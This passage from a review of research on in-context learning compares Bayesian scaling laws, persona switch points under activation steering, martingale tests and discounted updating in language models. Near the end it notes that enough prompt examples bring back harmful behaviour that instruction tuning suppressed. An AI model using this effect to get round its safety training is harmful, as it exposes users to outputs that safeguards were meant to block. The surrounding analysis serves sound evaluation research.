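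Park and colleagues say that the weights depend on context length, but a fixed mixture could produce some of the same error curves. Weights fitted on familiar chains slightly overestimate the error on unfamiliar ones, which is the best hint in their results that the weights depend on the context.

The two papers may also describe different stages of one process. Training could set the starting weights, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, and the context could then change them.

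### Forecasting the switch point

Predicting behaviour in new conditions is a harder test than fitting behaviour already observed. Bigelow and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in their work on belief dynamics. They filled the prompt with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a particular persona would, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. They measured the probability that the model would answer a new question as that persona would. Because of its training, the model was unlikely to answer as any of the five personas before it saw examples.

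They also steered the model by adding a vector to its internal state. The vector was the difference between the model's average internal states on two contrasting sets of prompts. Their formula adds the effects of steering and examples:

$$\text{log odds of the persona}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of the steering, $a$ is its effect per unit and $b$ is the log prior odds. The switch point is where the log odds reach zero:

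$$N^*(m)=\left[-\frac{b+a\,m}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

For example, if $b$ is −6, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, an unsteered model switches at 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds moves the switch to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 moves it to 64.

On data left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on average, and the correlation for the switch points was 0.97. Bigelow and colleagues report similar results when the model had to learn permuted sentiment labels for financial news.

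The success with steering is better evidence for the formula than the S-shaped curves are, because many formulas produce an S-shape. The prediction for steering is more specific: if steering adds a constant to the log odds, the same vector should move the whole curve by an amount that depends on $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and the prior.

However, the test left out only particular steering strengths when fitting the formula. To forecast a switch at 64 examples for one strength, the fit could use data from other strengths at 64 examples and beyond. The test therefore doesn't show that short prompts are enough to forecast what happens in long ones. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that it fits these better than the raw data. The pattern didn't hold under very strong steering, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no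 clear effect.

The personas also test a narrower kind of switch than the one from retrieval to estimation. Llama could already imitate a narcissist, so the examples only had to show which existing behaviour was wanted. A single predictor that selected among stored behaviours could produce these curves. The task with permuted labels comes closer to requiring the model to learn something new, but three labels give only six arrangements to select from.

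### Bayesian scaling laws

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, did test extrapolation from short contexts to long ones. Their law gives the probability of the next correct answer after $n$ examples:

$$\frac{\rho_+\,P_+^{\,Kn+1}+\rho_-\,P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+\,P_+^{\,Kn}+\rho_-\,P_-^{\,Kn}}.$$

The right task has prior probability $\rho_+$, and the alternatives have prior probability $\rho_-$. Each example has probability $P_+$ under the right task and $P_-$ under the alternatives, and $K$ lets an example count for more or less than one full Bayesian update. If $\rho_+$ is 1%, $P_+$ is 90%, $P_-$ is 30% and $K$ is 1, each example triples the odds of the right task. The probability of a correct answer rises from 31% with no examples to 57% with four and 89% with eight.

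The researchers compared this law with two power laws and a logistic curve. They first used small transformers trained on five artificial sources in equal proportions, fitting each law to the first 5% of the curve and predicting the rest:

| Law | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when predicting the last 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% |
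| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% |

(Errors are relative to the average probability.)

The Bayesian law was slightly worse at describing the whole curve but best at extrapolating. Its fitted priors were roughly equal for the five sources, which matches the training data.

The advantage was less clear on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. When the researchers fitted whole curves, the average error was 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.0% for the logistic curve and 16.8% for the simple power law. Most of the differences between laws were not statistically significant. Errors also varied widely between models, with about 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 29% for Gemma 2B.

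Further training can also worsen the fit. In the small transformers, all four laws became less accurate with more direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it, because the other laws fit equally well. Either a single predictor or a context-weighted mixture could produce any of these curves, and a good fit doesn't show that a network calculates a posterior. Feder and Urbanke make the same point about transformers whose loss comes close to the Bayesian ideal.

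### Tests of exact Bayesian updating

A more direct test looks for properties that every Bayesian predictor must have. When the order of the data carries no information, as with coin tosses, one such property is that a predictor can't change its expectations by imagining data. Suppose a predictor has observed 6 heads in 10 tosses and gives heads a probability of 7/12. If it generates the next toss itself and adds it to the context, the probability rises to 8/13 after heads and falls to 7/13 after tails. The average, weighted by how often it generates each, is

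$$\frac{7}{12}\times\frac{8}{13}+\frac{5}{12}\times\frac{7}{13}=\frac{7}{12}.$$

This is the martingale property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested it on models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model was given 50 coin tosses and generated more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor over 25 generated tosses but left it more often over 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up patient records that linked a symptom to a disease.

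Falck and colleagues take this to refute the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. It does refute exact Bayesian updating in those models, but the failures over long continuations are weaker evidence, because errors build up when a model reads its own output. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each toss would do so in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations. Falck and colleagues recognise this problem, so they mostly use short continuations.

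Passing the martingale test doesn't establish Bayesian updating either. The discounted counting that Gupta and colleagues fitted to models' coin predictions passes, because its next prediction, averaged over the possible outcomes of the next toss using its own probabilities, equals its current prediction. But its predictions depend on the order of the tosses, which doesn't affect exact Bayesian predictions for a coin of constant bias.

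Falck and colleagues also ran a test that could detect such discounting, measuring how quickly a model's uncertainty about a coin's bias shrank as it saw more tosses. In Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, the uncertainty shrank more slowly than it should have, as would happen if these models gave little weight to older tosses.

### How much do the departures cost?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian updating, but ask how much they worsen predictions. After 256 binary symbols, the extra loss relative to a Bayesian predictor was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B model. With four possible symbols, the extra losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, especially in short contexts, where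 raw frequencies assign zero probability to symbols that have not yet appeared.

These losses are small in absolute terms but large compared with the loss an ideal predictor incurs because it is still uncertain about the coin's bias. After 256 tosses, that uncertainty adds only about 0.003 bits per toss to the ideal predictor's loss. The 7B model's extra loss is seven times that, very roughly what a predictor would lose by using only the last 30 tosses. The model predicts well but fails to use much of the additional context.

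Chlon and colleagues also prove that averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the same examples never increases the expected loss if the order carries no information. Their data always come from one known family, so the small losses don't show how well a model would switch between a stored task and a new one.

Order effects also vary in direction. In Gupta and colleagues' coin experiments, recent tosses counted for more. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the same piece of evidence had a larger effect when it came first, with neutral text filling the other positions. This held in four of the configurations tested, including Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. A single discount on old evidence can't explain both results.

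### Forgetting and the switch point

Departures from exact updating affect forecasts because different kinds of forgetting move the switch in opposite directions. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) models forgetting by raising the posterior to a power $\gamma$ below one before each update. This multiplies the previous log odds by $\gamma$, so the prior fades along with the old evidence.

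In the earlier example of the 60% coin, the prior odds are 99 to 1 in favor of the stored coins, and each toss gives an average of 0.105 nats of evidence against them. Without forgetting, the switch comes after 44 tosses by the simple formula. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, it comes after only 23, because forgetting shrinks the prior. But the log odds in favor of a new coin can't exceed $0.105/0.05$, or 2.1, so the predictor never becomes more than 89% sure that the coin is new.

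If the evidence fades but the prior stays at full strength, as in the possible explanation of Kossen and colleagues' plateau, the evidence levels off at 2.1 nats. Overcoming the prior takes 4.6 nats, so the switch never happens.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors on coins to the models' initial preference for heads, but their own discount factor makes that explanation hard to defend. The value they fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 0.88, would reduce the weight of an initial preference by 92% within 20 tosses, so the preference would not explain why the model's predictions were still somewhat wrong after 100.

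### Testing at one prompt length and relying on another

Formulas that give similar predictions for short prompts can give very different ones for long prompts. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 12% after 16 examples and 50% after 64. Log odds of $-4+0.5\sqrt N$ after $N$ examples fit both measurements and predict 98% after 256 examples. A formula with the same prior, in which old evidence loses about 4% of its weight with each new example, also fits both but predicts only 59%. After four examples, the two formulas predict 5% and 3%, which would be hard to tell apart in an experiment.

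A low rate of unwanted behaviour in short prompts is therefore weak evidence about long ones. Arora and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's fitted prior probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought the behaviour back. In the numerical illustration of their law above, each example triples the odds, so making the behaviour ten times less likely at the start delays the switch by only about two examples. Bigelow and colleagues likewise warn that behaviour may change suddenly once the context passes a threshold.

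Longer prompts can also make a model less reliable, which none of these laws describes. Many models got worse near the end of their context windows, so Arora and colleagues used only the first 90% of each window.

A longer prompt does not always correct a model's mistakes either. Feder and Urbanke predict that language models will continue to have extra prediction loss on text unlike their training data, however long the prompt is, just like the predictor that knows only two coins. They also predict that this correspondence with Bayesian theory will fail where the training data are not fresh samples from a stable family of sources.

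The evidence for forecasting from short prompts comes mainly from Arora and colleagues' small transformers, where the first 5% of the curve predicted the rest fairly well. For pretrained language models, Arora and colleagues compared laws using whole curves, and Bigelow and colleagues based their forecasts on measurements across the full range of lengths. Testing a model at the prompt lengths people will use would be safer than extrapolating from shorter ones.
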